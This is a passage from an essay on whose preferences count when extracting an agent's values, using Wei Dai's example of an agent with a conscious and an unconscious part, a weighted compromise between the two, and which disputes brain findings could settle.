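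Dai objects to using only the conscious part's preferences because they aren't stable, so the result would depend on when someone extracted them. The same procedure would fund an opera house if it were applied when the person was 50. This instability is a problem for planned values, and also for reflection if the unconscious part can keep changing the agent's values while the agent reflects.

Dai also considers a compromise between the two parts, an approach he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, but says he doesn't understand the rationale for it. One possible argument is that both parts do badly under the present arrangement. The unconscious part is slow to adjust the agent's values, and the conscious part can't foresee how they will change. But a compromise needs a weight for each part. If helping the poor has weight w and status has weight 1 − w, the anonymous gift is worth 10w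 and the other is worth:

6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

The anonymous gift is better only if w is more than two-thirds. Nothing in the description of the agent says what w should be.

### What a brain finding could settle

A complete scan of Dai's agent could reveal that it had an unconscious part and what that part was seeking. This would settle a factual dispute between someone who thought the agent was a sincere idealist with changing tastes and someone who suspected a hidden motive, but the two could still disagree about the gift.

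Several disputes about real people are also partly factual. Yudkowsky's worry would be much more serious if people who lost their automatic reactions but could still plan stopped caring about their friends. Worley's proposal needs a common signal for good and bad, and the evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately in rats makes it less likely that one signal is enough. Schroeder's theory would be hard to defend if people who could no longer learn from reward went on wanting things as before. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would support hiding the lighter if researchers found that seeing it distorts the smoker's forecast of pleasure.

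Other disputes would remain after any finding of this kind. Two readers of *Huckleberry Finn* could agree that Huck's sympathy was automatic, that his guilt came from reflection, and even which circuits produced each, and still disagree about whether he wanted to turn Jim in.
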